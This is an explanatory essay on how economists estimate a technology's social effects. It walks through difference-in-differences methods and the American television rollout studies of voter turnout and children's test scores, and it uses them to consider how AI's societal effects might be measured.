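# Measuring AI's Effects on Society: What the Television Rollout Studies Can Teach

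## The problem of finding a comparison group

The social effects of a technology are the changes in how people vote, learn, work and spend time together that would not have happened without it. Economists estimate these effects by comparison, and television suits this method unusually well because it reached some places before others. American cities got their first stations at different times between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s, and television also expanded in stages in Canada, Norway, Indonesia and Italy. Researchers have compared places that already had television with places that did not yet have it to estimate its effects on voter turnout, school results and community life. Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request, reached most places with internet access almost at once, leaving few places without it to serve as a comparison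 group.

Researchers need places still waiting for television as a comparison group because comparing heavy viewers with light viewers introduces self-selection. People choose how much television to watch, and the traits behind that choice, such as schooling or income, also affect the outcome being studied.

*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), showed that the link between television and test scores can reverse depending on which family differences are controlled for. They used a 1965 survey of American pupils that recorded test scores, family details and hours of viewing. When they controlled for family background, such as race and parents' education, but not wealth, more viewing went with higher scores, and the link was highly significant. When they controlled for wealth, judged from the durable goods a household owned,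 but not background, more viewing went with lower scores. Wealthier households had more viewing and higher scores than others with similar backgrounds, so television looks beneficial if wealth is left out. Leaving out background makes it look harmful because pupils whose backgrounds favoured high scores tended to watch less.

A researcher could control for background and wealth, but the survey did not cover other traits, and nobody knows which way those would bias the comparison. The direction of the bias can also change over time. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that in more recent data wealthier households watch less television. A survey comparing students who use a chatbot daily with students who never use one would have the same problem, because either struggling students or keen ones might use it most.

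Comparing a whole society before and after a technology arrives avoids the question of who chose to use it, but other things change in the meantime. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, use American divorce law as an example. Between 1969 and 1985, many states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The national divorce rate rose from around three per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to over five by 1980, but divorce was also rising in states that kept their old laws, so the national figures alone can't show what the new laws did. Abadie and colleagues compared the two groups of states and estimated the average effect of reform at −0.22 divorces per thousand people, which they could not distinguish from zero.

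Ideally, researchers would compare a country with the same country in the same years without the new law, or without television. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide for practitioners, describes the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each place would have one outcome with the technology and another without it, and researchers can observe only one of them. The field's other methods are attempts to estimate the one they can't observe.

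### Difference-in-differences

The most common way to estimate what would have happened without a technology is difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in a group that got the technology and subtracts the change in a group that did not. For example, if town A gets television between two elections and town B does not, the estimated effect on turnout is the change in town A's turnout minus the change in town B's.

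| Turnout (percent) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (gets television) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Town B (no television) | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| A minus B | 10 | 7 | −3 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is (55 − 60) − (48 − 50) = −3 points. Someone who compared the towns only at the second election would find turnout seven points higher in the one with television, while someone who looked only at town A would attribute its whole five-point drop to television. Difference-in-differences removes both A's initial ten-point lead and the two-point decline that B had without television.

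Baker and colleagues work through the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states adopted and others declined. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose from 419.2 to 428.5 in the average county of an expanding state, and from 474.0 to 483.1 in the average county of a state that did not expand. The two rises are almost equal, which leaves an estimate of 0.1 extra deaths per 100,000. Weighting counties by population changes the estimate to 2.6 fewer deaths. Both estimates are valid, but the first is for the average county and the second is for the average adult. A study of television and turnout has to make the same choice between the typical county and the typical voter.

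An estimate from only two towns is unreliable, though, because a scandal in A or a snowstorm in B on polling day could produce a three-point difference even if television had no effect. Interviewing more voters would not fix this, because everyone in A got television together and lived through the same scandal. Town A is a cluster, a unit whose members get the technology together and so cannot count as independent cases. Abadie and colleagues make a similar point about comparing California, which reformed its divorce law in 1970, with New York, which had not. They argue that even if the method is right on average, each state's own fluctuations are likely to make a two-state comparison misleading. The remedy is to compare more towns or states.

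### Parallel trends

The figure of −3 is an effect of television only if town A, without television, would have lost two points just as B did and ended at 58. Economists call this assumption parallel trends: both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology. If Y(0) stands for turnout without television and E for an average, it reads

$$E[Y_{after}(0) - Y_{before}(0) \mid \text{A}] = E[Y_{after}(0) - Y_{before}(0) \mid \text{B}]$$

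The assumption allows the two towns to differ in level by any amount. It concerns only how they would have moved.

Whether a comparison between places that got a technology early and places that got it later is believable depends a lot on why some got it first. Baker and colleagues consider two ways state legislatures might have decided whether to expand Medicaid. If legislatures looked only at their state's long-run death rate, there is little problem as long as year-to-year fluctuations are alike in both groups, because a permanent difference between the groups cancels out when one compares their changes over time. If legislatures reacted to an unusually high death rate in 2013, the comparison is less reliable, because the rate might have fallen the next year anyway. Television stations in the United States tended to open first in bigger and richer markets. This doesn't bias estimates of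 television's effect on turnout if size and wealth affect only the level of turnout, but it can bias them a good deal if turnout in big, rich cities was already following a different trend.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the recent methods literature, adds a less obvious worry about the unit of measurement. Town B's fall from 50 to 48 is a drop of two points, or four percent. If A would also have lost four percent, it would have ended at 57.6 instead of 58, and the estimate shrinks from −3 to −2.6. Trends that are parallel in points are generally not parallel in percentages, and it is often unclear which version to believe. The two estimates are close here because the towns start at similar levels. They would differ more if one town started at three times the level of the other.

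Nobody can observe what would have happened in town A without the technology, so researchers look at the years before it arrived. If A and B rose and fell together over the previous five elections, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so. The reforming and non-reforming states in the divorce data pass this check because the estimated gaps in their earlier trends are close to zero and rarely exceed 0.1 divorces per thousand. The check can reveal that a town was in long decline before its first broadcast.

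Comparing earlier elections cannot establish parallel trends because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it measures the gap in the wrong period. If A's main employer closes in the year the station opens, the results of earlier elections will not reflect the closure.

The check can also miss a drift that was there all along. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth) simulated the designs of 12 published economics papers, adding to each a steady drift between the groups that the usual check would catch only half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the effect the paper had reported, and the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 24 percent of the time. Roth gives a simple example with one period before the technology and one after, equally precise estimates, and no real effect. A steady drift is then as easy to detect after the technology arrives as before.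 If the check catches the drift half the time, the main comparison will show a false effect half the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

Selecting studies that pass the check can even increase the bias. Both the check and the main estimate usually measure change from the same baseline, the last period before arrival. Suppose turnout in A is slowly gaining on turnout in B, and by chance A has poor turnout in the baseline election. The poor year hides the earlier gain, so the study passes, and it also exaggerates the later gain. In one of Roth's designs, this selection more than doubled the bias in the first period after treatment. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a later set of simulations, found the same pattern, with more false positives among the studies that passed. With 1,000 units, the check caught a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 63 percent of runs. (A standard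 deviation measures the spread of scores.) Over five periods, that drift adds up to a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for many social outcomes.

Abadie and colleagues know these results but still think researchers should run the check, because it rules out at least some bad comparisons. That seems right, but passing should count for little unless the researcher also reports how large a drift the check could have missed. Baker and colleagues do this for Medicaid. The largest one-year gap between the groups before the expansion was about four deaths per 100,000. If the trends could have diverged by that much again in 2014, the estimate of 2.6 fewer deaths becomes a range from 6.6 fewer to 1.4 more, and once they allow for statistical noise, from 11.1 fewer to 5.1 more. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the expansion saved lives.

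### Why a staggered rollout helps

In a staggered rollout, a technology arrives in different places or groups at different dates. Suppose a third town, C, gets television eight years after A. Until then, C can serve as a comparison for A, and it may be a better one than B if B never gets a station. A place that never gets television may be remote or poor in ways that would have made it change differently from A anyway, while C is at least the sort of place that a broadcaster eventually wanted to reach. But as Baker and colleagues point out for Medicaid, places that join late may have chosen when to join because of how things were going there. This is less of a concern where an engineering schedule or a licensing queue determined the dates.

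Staggered openings also make it less likely that a coincidence explains the results. A factory closure in town A can explain a drop in its turnout the year its station opens, but not a similar drop in town C when C's station opens eight years later. If turnout falls in thirty towns, each when its own station opens, any other cause would have to reach those towns on about the same schedule as television. Paved roads or electricity might have done so, and in that case even a large number of opening dates would not separate their effects from television's.

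Once the last town gets television, no town without it remains for comparison, so Baker and colleagues drop every period after the last group joins. Using early adopters as the comparison for late ones can mislead, because television may still be changing the early towns. Simple regressions that make this comparison can even get the sign of the effect wrong. With a staggered rollout, researchers can therefore mostly measure the effect of having a technology only for as long as others lacked it, which for television could be years.

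### Access, use and other people

Some people in town A may not have watched television even after the town got a signal. The −3 is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered access, including on people who never use it. If only half of A's households buy a set, the other half still count toward A's average. This is often what a government wants to know when it decides whether to license a station. It is harder to use for judging television itself because, as Gentzkow and Shapiro point out for years of broadcast availability, the same figure could come from a large effect on a few households or a small effect on nearly all of them.

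Comparing households that bought a set with those that did not would reintroduce self-selection. An instrument avoids this problem. It is something that shifts use of a technology and affects the outcome only through that use. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the date when television reached a local market as an instrument for whether children had a set at home, since families did not choose when the station opened. In the invented towns, if half of A's households had a set by the second election and none of B's did, the effect on turnout per household with a set is −3 divided by 0.5, or −6 points. That figure describes the households that bought a set because the signal arrived. It is valid only if the station changed turnout in no other way, so that households without a set voted exactly as before.

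Television may affect people who don't own a set. A man without one can stay home on election day because his neighbours, who have one, no longer talk about the council. This is a spillover, an effect of one person's or place's use on others, including those in the comparison group. Spillovers can also cross town lines. If town A's signal reaches town B and causes one of the two points B lost in turnout, then B would have lost only one point without television, and the effect on A is −4 rather than the estimated −3. Researchers can reduce spillovers between towns by choosing comparison towns beyond the transmitter's reach.

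Distance does not help a researcher measure a common effect, the part of a technology's effect that is the same for everyone and so cancels out of any comparison between groups. Suppose that television leads the national parties to give up local meetings, and that this lowers turnout by one point in every town in the country, including those without television. A's real loss from television is again four points, but the estimate is again three, because B has lost the same point and the subtraction removes it. Adding a hundred towns would make the estimate of −3 more precise, but it would still leave out the fourth point. To measure that point, a researcher would need a country that television had not reached, or an assumption about how national turnout would have changed without television.

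## Television and voter turnout in the United States, 1940–1972

Voter turnout in the United States fell in the decades after television arrived. Outside the South, turnout in congressional elections was lower in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1950s, by 13 percentage points in presidential years and 11 points in off-years, when there is no presidential election. Education and income, which are usually associated with higher turnout, rose over the same period, and many legal barriers to registration disappeared. In the South, the return of Black voters to the polls masked part of the decline.

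Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) compared counties that got television at different dates to estimate how much of the decline in turnout television caused. The estimate was about half in off-years and possibly a quarter in presidential years. The evidence that turnout fell faster in counties that already had television is fairly good. The evidence for "half" is weaker, because that estimate depends on television's continuing effect after every county had it, when no comparison group remained.

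### The rollout and the licence freeze

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed television for commercial broadcasting on 1 July 1941. Less than a year later the government banned the construction of new stations to save materials for the war. Existing stations stayed on the air, but fewer than 20,000 sets were in use nationwide. The FCC issued more than 100 new licences between 1946 and 1948, and by 1950 signals reached half the population. In September 1948, however, it stopped issuing licences after finding that its plan for allocating frequencies left too little space between neighbouring markets, so their signals interfered. Redrawing the plan took until April 1952.

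Television arrived in three waves. A few large markets had stations before the end of World War II. Another group got them between 1945 and 1951, mostly in 1948 and 1949, and the rest got them in 1952 or later.

Households bought sets quickly once they could receive a signal. In many markets ownership rose from nothing to about 70 percent of households in roughly five years, and by 1950 households with a set were already watching more than four and a half hours a day. This speed matters for the method because, if ownership had taken twenty years to rise that far, the late counties would have had their own stations before any effect on the early ones became visible.

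Gentzkow took the stations' opening dates from a yearbook for advertisers and station managers, and assigned every county to the television market whose stations its residents mostly watch. A county counts as having television from the first year in which a station in its market broadcast for at least four months. The market boundaries date from 2003, but they fit the early period reasonably well. In the 1950 census, average set ownership was at most 1 percent in every market that had no station yet. He dropped 13 of the 205 markets, all small, because their first station opened in 1960 or later and their residents had long been watching stations in neighboring markets. Including them shrinks the estimated effect somewhat. He measured turnout in about 3,000 counties as the votes cast for Congress divided by the number of adults legally entitled to vote.

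### Which counties got television early

The counties in the three waves differed in several ways that could matter for voting.

| First station | Counties | Average population (1960) | Income per head (1959) | Percent urban (1950) | Turnout in 1940 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1944 | 83 | 466,960 | $2,044 | 60.4 | 73.1 |
| 1945–1951 | 1,052 | 76,057 | $1,391 | 31.6 | 57.4 |
| 1952 or later | 1,823 | 31,278 | $1,298 | 26.0 | 55.2 |

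Broadcasters applied first for the markets where they expected to make money. A market's population and total income (both in logarithms) account for 69 percent of the variation in the year it got television. The war and the freeze lengthened the gaps between the waves but mostly did not change the order. The remaining variation was not significantly related to seven other traits, including schooling, race, urbanisation and turnout in 1940.

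Difference-in-differences removes constant differences in turnout between places, but it can still be biased by another change that spread through the country in the same order as television. If something else began to discourage voters in the biggest cities in the mid-1940s, in mid-sized cities a few years later and in small towns in the early 1950s, a simple comparison would attribute its effect to television.

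To guard against this, Gentzkow allowed each county its own permanent level of turnout. He also allowed each region its own change in every election year, because voting in the South was changing for reasons unrelated to television. Finally, he let turnout follow a different path over time depending on a county's population, income and 1940 turnout. The path is a fourth-order polynomial, a curve that can change direction up to three times, so it can follow a trend that began in large cities, faded and reversed.

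The other remedy is to compare rural counties with each other. Television signals from a big city reached roughly 100 miles, so some rural counties got television early. The Chicago market contains both Cook County, which in 1950 was 99 percent urban with 4,726 people per square mile, and Newton County, Indiana, which had no urban population and 27 people per square mile. Newton got television when Cook did only because of its location. A researcher can compare Newton with equally rural counties that no early station reached. Neither side of the comparison includes a big city, so a shock to big-city voting should not affect the result. This still assumes that rural counties near large cities were not changing for other reasons, such as suburban growth.

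### The regression and its results

The main regression puts these pieces together:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_{rt} + \gamma\,TV_{it} + \beta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here Y is turnout, in percent, in county i in year t. The term α is the county's permanent level and δ is the change that all counties in region r share in year t. X holds the controls: the county's demographic traits, the time paths just described, and the gap between the Republican and Democratic vote shares, since close races draw more voters. The last term, ε, is whatever remains. TV counts the years since the first station opened:

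$$TV_{it} = \max(0,\; t - \tau_i)$$

where τ is the opening year, or 1946 for counties whose stations opened earlier, since hardly anyone owned a set during the war. The coefficient γ is thus the change in turnout, in percentage points, for each additional year of television. In a county whose station opened in 1948, TV equals 4 in 1952, and a γ of −0.136 means that television had cost it about half a point of turnout by then. Gentzkow preferred a steadily growing effect to a single drop because ownership spread gradually and because people who stop following the news lose touch with politics over time.

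The estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets. Both columns include the county and region-year terms and the closeness of the race. The second adds the demographic traits and the time paths.

| Points of turnout per year of television | Without further controls | With further controls |
|---|---|---|
| All elections | −0.416 (0.049) | −0.136 (0.041) |
| Off-years | −0.489 (0.058) | −0.196 (0.048) |
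| Presidential years | −0.332 (0.047) | −0.067 (0.044) |

The off-year effect is about four times its standard error. The presidential-year effect is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The controls remove two thirds of the overall estimate, so most of the raw association between television and falling turnout came from turnout changing differently in large, rich counties than in small, poor ones. Unmeasured traits might account for more of the estimate. But adding further time paths for urbanisation, population density and race leaves the off-year estimate between −0.187 and −0.193, so any remaining bias would probably come from less obvious traits.

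A simpler comparison of the three waves gives a reason to trust the estimates with controls. If television lowers turnout by the same amount each year everywhere, turnout in early counties should fall relative to late ones only until the late ones get television too, and then the gap should hold steady. Without the further controls, turnout in the earliest wave fell by 0.51 points a year relative to the last wave up to 1950, and kept falling by 0.31 points a year after 1952. Getting television earlier can't easily explain the decline after 1952. With the full controls, the relative change is −0.40 points a year up to 1950, and after 1952 it is +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The middle wave shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a relative fall of 0.11 points a year before 1952 and almost none afterwards. However, that fall starts in 1946, while most of the wave's stations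 opened in 1948 or 1949, so part of it may have come before television.

To compare similar counties, Gentzkow also split them into thirds by population, density, urbanisation, income, schooling and 1940 turnout, and ran the regression separately in each third. All eighteen estimates are negative and seventeen are significant. The effect is larger in the least dense third (−0.447) than in the densest (−0.289), which is hard to explain by a hidden shock to big cities. But these regressions leave out the time paths, and most of the estimates are closer to the raw −0.416 than to −0.136. Splitting the counties also did not make the timing random, since demographic traits still predicted which of the least urban counties got television after the freeze. The split samples are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

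The standard errors are probably too small. Gentzkow clustered them by county, but counties got television when a station began broadcasting, and each station served a whole market. Counties in the same market, such as Cook and Newton, are therefore not independent cases. The sample had some 3,000 counties but only about 190 markets, so clustering by market would likely widen the errors. The off-year estimate is four times its standard error and could remain statistically significant with wider errors, but the presidential estimate has no such margin.

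### From a yearly effect to a share of the decline

By simple multiplication, a loss of 0.196 points a year is about 2 points a decade. Off-year turnout outside the South had been falling by 3.4 points a decade, so television would account for nearly 60 percent of the decline. The same calculation for presidential years gives 0.7 points out of 3.2, or 22 percent.

This treats a county where nearly everyone bought a set at once the same as one where few did, and it assumes that the twentieth year of television lowers turnout as much as the first. But Gentzkow found that the effect more than doubles with a one-standard-deviation increase in the speed of adoption predicted from a county's traits. He therefore calculated what turnout would have been without television in each county outside the South, under three assumptions about the shape of the effect, and assumed that the effect stopped growing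 in 1970. Dividing the results by the declines of 11 and 13 points gives the shares in the table.

| Assumed effect of each year of television | Off-year loss by 1970 | Share of decline | Presidential-year loss by 1970 | Share of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every county and year | 4.1 points | 37% | 1.3 points | 10% |
| Differs between counties, constant over time | 9.5 points | 86% | 6.2 points | 48% |
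| Differs between counties, changes with time (his preferred version) | 5.6 points | about 50% | 3.1 points | 24% |

The headline figures, a half for off-years and a quarter for presidential years, come from the bottom row of the table. The full range of estimates runs from a third to nearly nine tenths for off-years, and from a tenth to a half for presidential years. His estimates of how quickly the effect fades are also uncertain, with the effect of an extra year of television dying out after 6 years or after 93, depending on which differences between counties the regression allows for. He concluded that readers should treat the totals with "a great deal of caution".

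More counties would not fix this. Suppose one county gets a station in 1948 and another in 1953, and each year of television lowers off-year turnout by 0.196 points. By 1963 the early county has lost 2.9 points and the late one 2.0, a gap of about one point. If television stops doing further harm in 1963, perhaps because NBC and CBS lengthened their evening news that year, the gap stays at about one point. If the harm continues until 1970, the losses grow to 4.3 and 3.3 points, and the gap is still about one point. Comparing the counties therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and the region-year term δ absorbs the difference, even though the early county's total loss is about 50% larger in the second case.

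Turnout fell most steeply between 1960 and 1974, when virtually every county had television. The rollout can therefore show only how getting television a few years earlier affected a county in the late 1940s and 1950s. The claim that television kept lowering turnout through the 1960s depends on an assumption about how its effect changed over time.

The estimates in the table could also be too small. The region-year term absorbs any effect that television had on a whole region in a given year, so if that effect lowered turnout, the estimates leave out part of television's total effect.

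### Television and local news

Television may have lowered turnout by drawing people away from media that carried more politics. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes. Local stations usually scheduled half an hour of news, but sport and weather took up twenty minutes of it. In 1950 and 1955, network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television. A television market also covered a large area with many local races, so a station could say little about any one of them, whereas its coverage of the presidential race was relevant to all its viewers. If so, television should have reduced turnout most in off-years, when only state, district and local offices are at stake, and the regression results support this.

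Radio listening fell from four hours per household per day in 1950 to just over two in 1955. Gentzkow studied the effect on political news using the 1952 National Election Study, which surveyed 1,899 Americans of voting age in the last year of the freeze, when access to television depended most on chance. In the whole sample, 79 percent had read about the campaign in a newspaper and 70 percent had heard about it on the radio. With other traits held constant, the newspaper figure was 11 percentage points lower, and the radio figure 28 points lower, in counties with television than in counties without it.

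People in counties with television also knew less about who was running. Before the election, interviewers asked respondents whom they planned to vote for and recorded whether they named an actual candidate. Those in counties with television were 25 percentage points less likely to name a House candidate, with a standard error of 12 points. There was no significant difference for senators or governors, who run statewide. After the election, voters in counties with television were 34 points less likely to name a candidate for the House, 24 points less likely for the Senate and 11 points less likely for governor, though the difference for governor was not significant. This ordering is what one would expect if television displaced local news, but the sizes are hard to believe, since only 26 percent of the whole sample could name a House candidate before the election.

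The survey covers only one year, so a researcher can't subtract each county's usual level of political knowledge the way the turnout regression subtracts its usual turnout. Counties with television were richer and better educated, and richer and better educated people knew more about politics, so the most obvious bias would hide a negative effect of television rather than create one. Some other permanent difference between the two sets of counties could still bias the comparison.

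Gentzkow added a test that does use change over time. Stations in television markets with more congressional districts can give each race less airtime, so television should reduce off-year turnout more in those markets. As predicted, the off-year effect was 18 percent larger in a market with one standard deviation more districts (about six). In presidential years, the number of districts made no difference after controls were added. But in the 1952 survey, television did not reduce people's knowledge of their House candidates any more in markets with more districts. This conflicts with the explanation that extra districts lower turnout by reducing what voters know.

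Better evidence on local news has since come from the newspapers themselves. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) compares newspapers in mid-sized markets that got television just before the freeze with those in markets that got it just after. This avoids much of the bias that arises because big, rich cities got television first. The paper uses data on circulation, prices and advertising for 1,963 American dailies from 1944 to 1964, and counts of the stories in four issues a year of 102 papers from 1946 to 1955. Television cut circulation by 3.1 percent and the number of original local stories by 10.1 percent, while the fall in national news from the wire services was small and not significant. So even people who kept their subscription got less local news. The paper also finds that voters became less likely to split their ticket, choosing one party for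 president and another for Congress, especially in House races. People who know little about a local candidate may well fall back on the party.

The 3.1 percent fall in circulation is much smaller than the 11-point fall in campaign reading in the 1952 survey. Perhaps people kept buying the paper but skipped the politics, or the papers printed less of it. The survey comparison may also exaggerate the fall in reading. I would put more weight on the newspaper figures, which follow the same towns over time.

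Television may also have affected voting in ways unrelated to news. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, used the same American rollout with Social Security work histories and estimated that the launch of a station lowered the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because more older people retired. If television led people to retire earlier, it could also have changed how they spent their evenings, whom they met and whether they voted. Gentzkow claims only that information was an important part of the explanation, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

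### Later re-estimates

If television lowered turnout by drawing people away from political news, it should have lowered it less in places that had little political news already. Campante and Hojman (2010), in *Media and Polarization*, tested something close to this by re-running the regression for 1940 to 1967 with counties split by the share of homes that had a radio in 1940. After television arrived, turnout rose in counties where radios were rare and fell where nearly every home had one. They argue that television was the first easy source of political information in places without radio and a poorer substitute elsewhere. But radio ownership also follows income, and the effect was positive in their poorest third of counties too (+0.19 points a year), so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. Researchers have also found cases in Canada and Norway where television did not lower turnout.

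Their overall estimates are weaker than the original ones. Without controls, turnout fell by 0.244 points per year of television across all counties (standard error 0.056). With controls, it fell by 0.073 (0.059), and among counties lying within a single congressional district it fell by 0.013 (0.080). Neither of the last two estimates is distinguishable from zero. Unlike the original regression, theirs left out the closeness of the race, because they were studying that as an outcome, and they reported that including it makes the television coefficient larger. Their main version also had no time paths. The ranges around their estimates include the original estimate of −0.136, so the two studies do not contradict each other, and in the 2013 version of the paper Campante and Hojman still concluded that turnout fell with television. But a reasonable change of controls can halve the estimated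 effect, so quoting it to three decimal places overstates its precision.

Both studies also use regressions that treat early adopters as part of the comparison group for late ones. This does no harm if television's effect is the same in every county and constant over time, but Gentzkow had shown that it is not. Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis*, replicated a large set of political science papers because so many of them use such regressions.

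No one seems to have re-estimated the television study with the newer methods. The closest work is *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), which re-estimated a related study by Gentzkow and others of how the number of local newspapers affects turnout, using an estimator that requires only parallel trends. A placebo check compared turnout in the years before a county gained or lost a paper with turnout in counties where the number stayed the same. The difference was small and not significant.

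The same method would be harder to apply to television. Newspapers opened and closed throughout the period, so there were always counties where nothing had changed. By 1954, most of the last counties to get television had a station, which left few for comparison. A re-estimate that used only counties still without television would have a large comparison group for the elections from 1946 to 1952. It could test whether turnout really dropped in the first few years after a station opened, but it would provide very little evidence about the 1960s.

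## Preschool television and test scores in the United States

A new television station reached a town's children at different ages. If the station opened in 1954, a baby born that year had television from the start, while a six-year-old had already spent most of early childhood without it. Gentzkow and Shapiro used these age differences to test whether television before school age lowered test scores in adolescence. They estimated that each year with a set at home between the ages of two and six raised scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. They couldn't distinguish that from zero, but they could rule out a large harm.

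Many people expected preschool television to do a lot of harm. In 2001 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that parents severely restrict preschool viewing, and some writers blamed television for the 1970s fall in verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Much of the evidence came from comparing heavy viewers with light ones, which can make television look harmful or not, as the 1965 survey shows.

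### Comparing grades within a town

The test scores come from the Coleman Study, a survey the US Office of Education ran in the autumn of 1965. Gentzkow and Shapiro used scores from 346,562 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12 at 800 high schools and the lower schools that fed them. The pupils took tests in mathematics, spatial reasoning, vocabulary and reading, and the older two grades also took one in general knowledge. Most of the twelfth graders were born in 1948, the ninth graders in 1951 and the sixth graders in 1954, so their early childhoods span the years when television spread.

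Gentzkow and Shapiro explain the method with two cities, one that got television in 1948 and one that got it in 1954.

| Grade in 1965 | Year of birth | Television in the 1948 city | Television in the 1954 city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1948 | From birth | From age six |
| 9 | 1951 | From birth | From age three |
| 6 | 1954 | From birth | From birth |

If preschool television harms learning, the twelfth graders in the 1954 city should do well compared with the younger pupils there, because they had the least preschool television. There should be no such pattern in the 1948 city, where all three grades had television throughout their preschool years.

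The scores in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose twelfth graders in the 1954 city score 49 and sixth graders 43, a gap of six points, while in the 1948 city the scores are 52 and 50, a gap of two. The sixth graders in the 1954 city had television for all five years from age two to age six, and the twelfth graders had it for only one of those years. The twelfth graders in the 1954 city therefore had four fewer years of television than the sixth graders, and the gap there is four points larger than in the 1948 city (6 − 2), so the estimated effect is −1 point per year.

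Comparing grades within a city removes anything that lowers all its scores equally, such as poor schools. Subtracting the 1948 city's gap removes anything that makes scores differ between grades in every city, such as weak pupils dropping out before grade 12. Comparing grades also removes any effect common to all three grades, such as parents in both cities helping less with homework because they were watching television.

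This is difference-in-differences with birth years in place of election years. The parallel trends assumption is that, without television, the gap in scores between twelfth and sixth graders would have been the same in cities that got television early as in cities that got it late. The assumption could fail if, for example, schools in big cities, which got television first, were improving faster than schools in small towns. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore let the effect of a market's population and income on scores differ by grade.

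They also checked for other differences that could bias their estimates. The remaining variation in exposure was not significantly related to pupils' family traits, such as parents' education or car ownership. Of twelve teacher characteristics, only the number of subjects taught was related to it, and one such result in twelve tests is not surprising. Moving house was another possible problem, because they assumed that pupils had grown up where they went to school. About 72 percent had spent most of their lives in the same locality, and the estimates were generally more positive for pupils who had stayed in their state. This is reassuring, since mistakes about where pupils grew up would tend to push the estimate towards zero.

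### From opening dates to years with a set

Families could watch television once a station opened, but not all of them did. Gentzkow and Shapiro wanted to measure the effect of a year with a set at home, so they first estimated how many such years the average child in each county and grade had. They added up the share of households that owned a set in each year that the children were aged two to six. In their example, 10 percent of households in a county own a set when the twelfth graders are two, and the share rises by one point a year to 14 percent when they are six. Average exposure is then 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.6 years.

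Comparing scores in places with high and low exposure would have brought back self-selection, because families decided when to buy a set. So they used the opening date as an instrument, and estimated the effect in two stages. The first predicts exposure from the opening date and the pupil's grade. The second relates test scores to predicted exposure, which leaves out the part that depended on local buying decisions. The second-stage equation is:

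$$y_{gc} = \beta\,TV_{gc} + \theta_g W_c + \delta_c + \gamma_g + \varepsilon_{gc}$$

y is the average score of grade g in place c, and TV is the number of preschool years those students were exposed to television. W is the market's population and income, δ is the effect of the place's permanent characteristics, γ is the effect of factors common to the grade across places, and ε is the error term. The coefficient β is the effect of one more preschool year with a television at home.

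For the first stage, Gentzkow and Shapiro sorted markets into early (a station by 1948), middle (1949 to 1951) and late (1952 or after), based on the licence freeze. The table below shows how exposure and average scores in the middle and late markets differed from those in early markets, after subtracting the same difference for sixth graders. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in exposure gives a rough effect per year of exposure for each group.

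| Pupils | Exposure (years) | Average score (standard deviations) | Score per year of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 9, middle markets | −0.26 | −0.008 | +0.03 |
| Grade 9, late markets | −0.76 | −0.008 | +0.01 |
| Grade 12, middle markets | −0.71 | −0.035 | +0.05 |
| Grade 12, late markets | −1.09 | −0.014 | +0.01 |

The opening dates strongly affected exposure, reducing it by more than a year for twelfth graders in late markets. All four groups had less television and slightly lower scores, so the estimated effect per year is positive, but each score difference is about as large as its standard error or smaller. Twelfth graders in late markets also missed more television than those in middle markets but had a smaller drop in scores, whereas a steady benefit from television would have produced a larger one.

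The estimate gives most weight to children whose families bought a set because a station had opened, and it is valid only if the station affected scores in no other way. If four-year-olds watched at a neighbour's house, the estimated effect per set would be too large.

Children who started watching early could also have still been watching more in 1965, in which case the study would be measuring the effects of later viewing as well as early viewing. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no significant relationship between station opening dates and the hours that pupils reported watching in 1965.

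### The size of the effect

The main estimates, with controls for family traits that can matter differently in each grade, are as follows.

| Test | Effect of one more year of exposure (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four tests | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Vocabulary | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reading | +0.06 | 0.03 |
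| General knowledge | +0.07 | 0.04 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect runs from about −0.03 to +0.08, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could rule out harms larger than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. This limit on harm is their best-supported result. The gains in reading and general knowledge are close to statistically significant, and they are plausible because laboratory studies had found that three- and five-year-olds can learn unfamiliar words from television. But picking the two best results out of five subjects makes them look stronger than they are, and Gentzkow and Shapiro were reluctant to read much into the differences between tests.

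The standard errors are more believable than those in the turnout study because Gentzkow and Shapiro clustered them by television market (136 clusters) instead of by county.

To judge whether 0.03 is large, they compared it with the gains in two American experiments that offered preschool education to randomly chosen children from poor families. The Perry Preschool Study gave children two years of part-day classes at ages three and four, and at age 14 they scored about half a standard deviation above the control group, or 0.25 per year of the programme. The Carolina Abecedarian Project provided full-day care for five years, and the gain at age 15 was about a third of a standard deviation, or 0.07 to 0.08 per year. The largest harm from television consistent with the data, 0.03 per year, is less than half the yearly gain from the Abecedarian Project.

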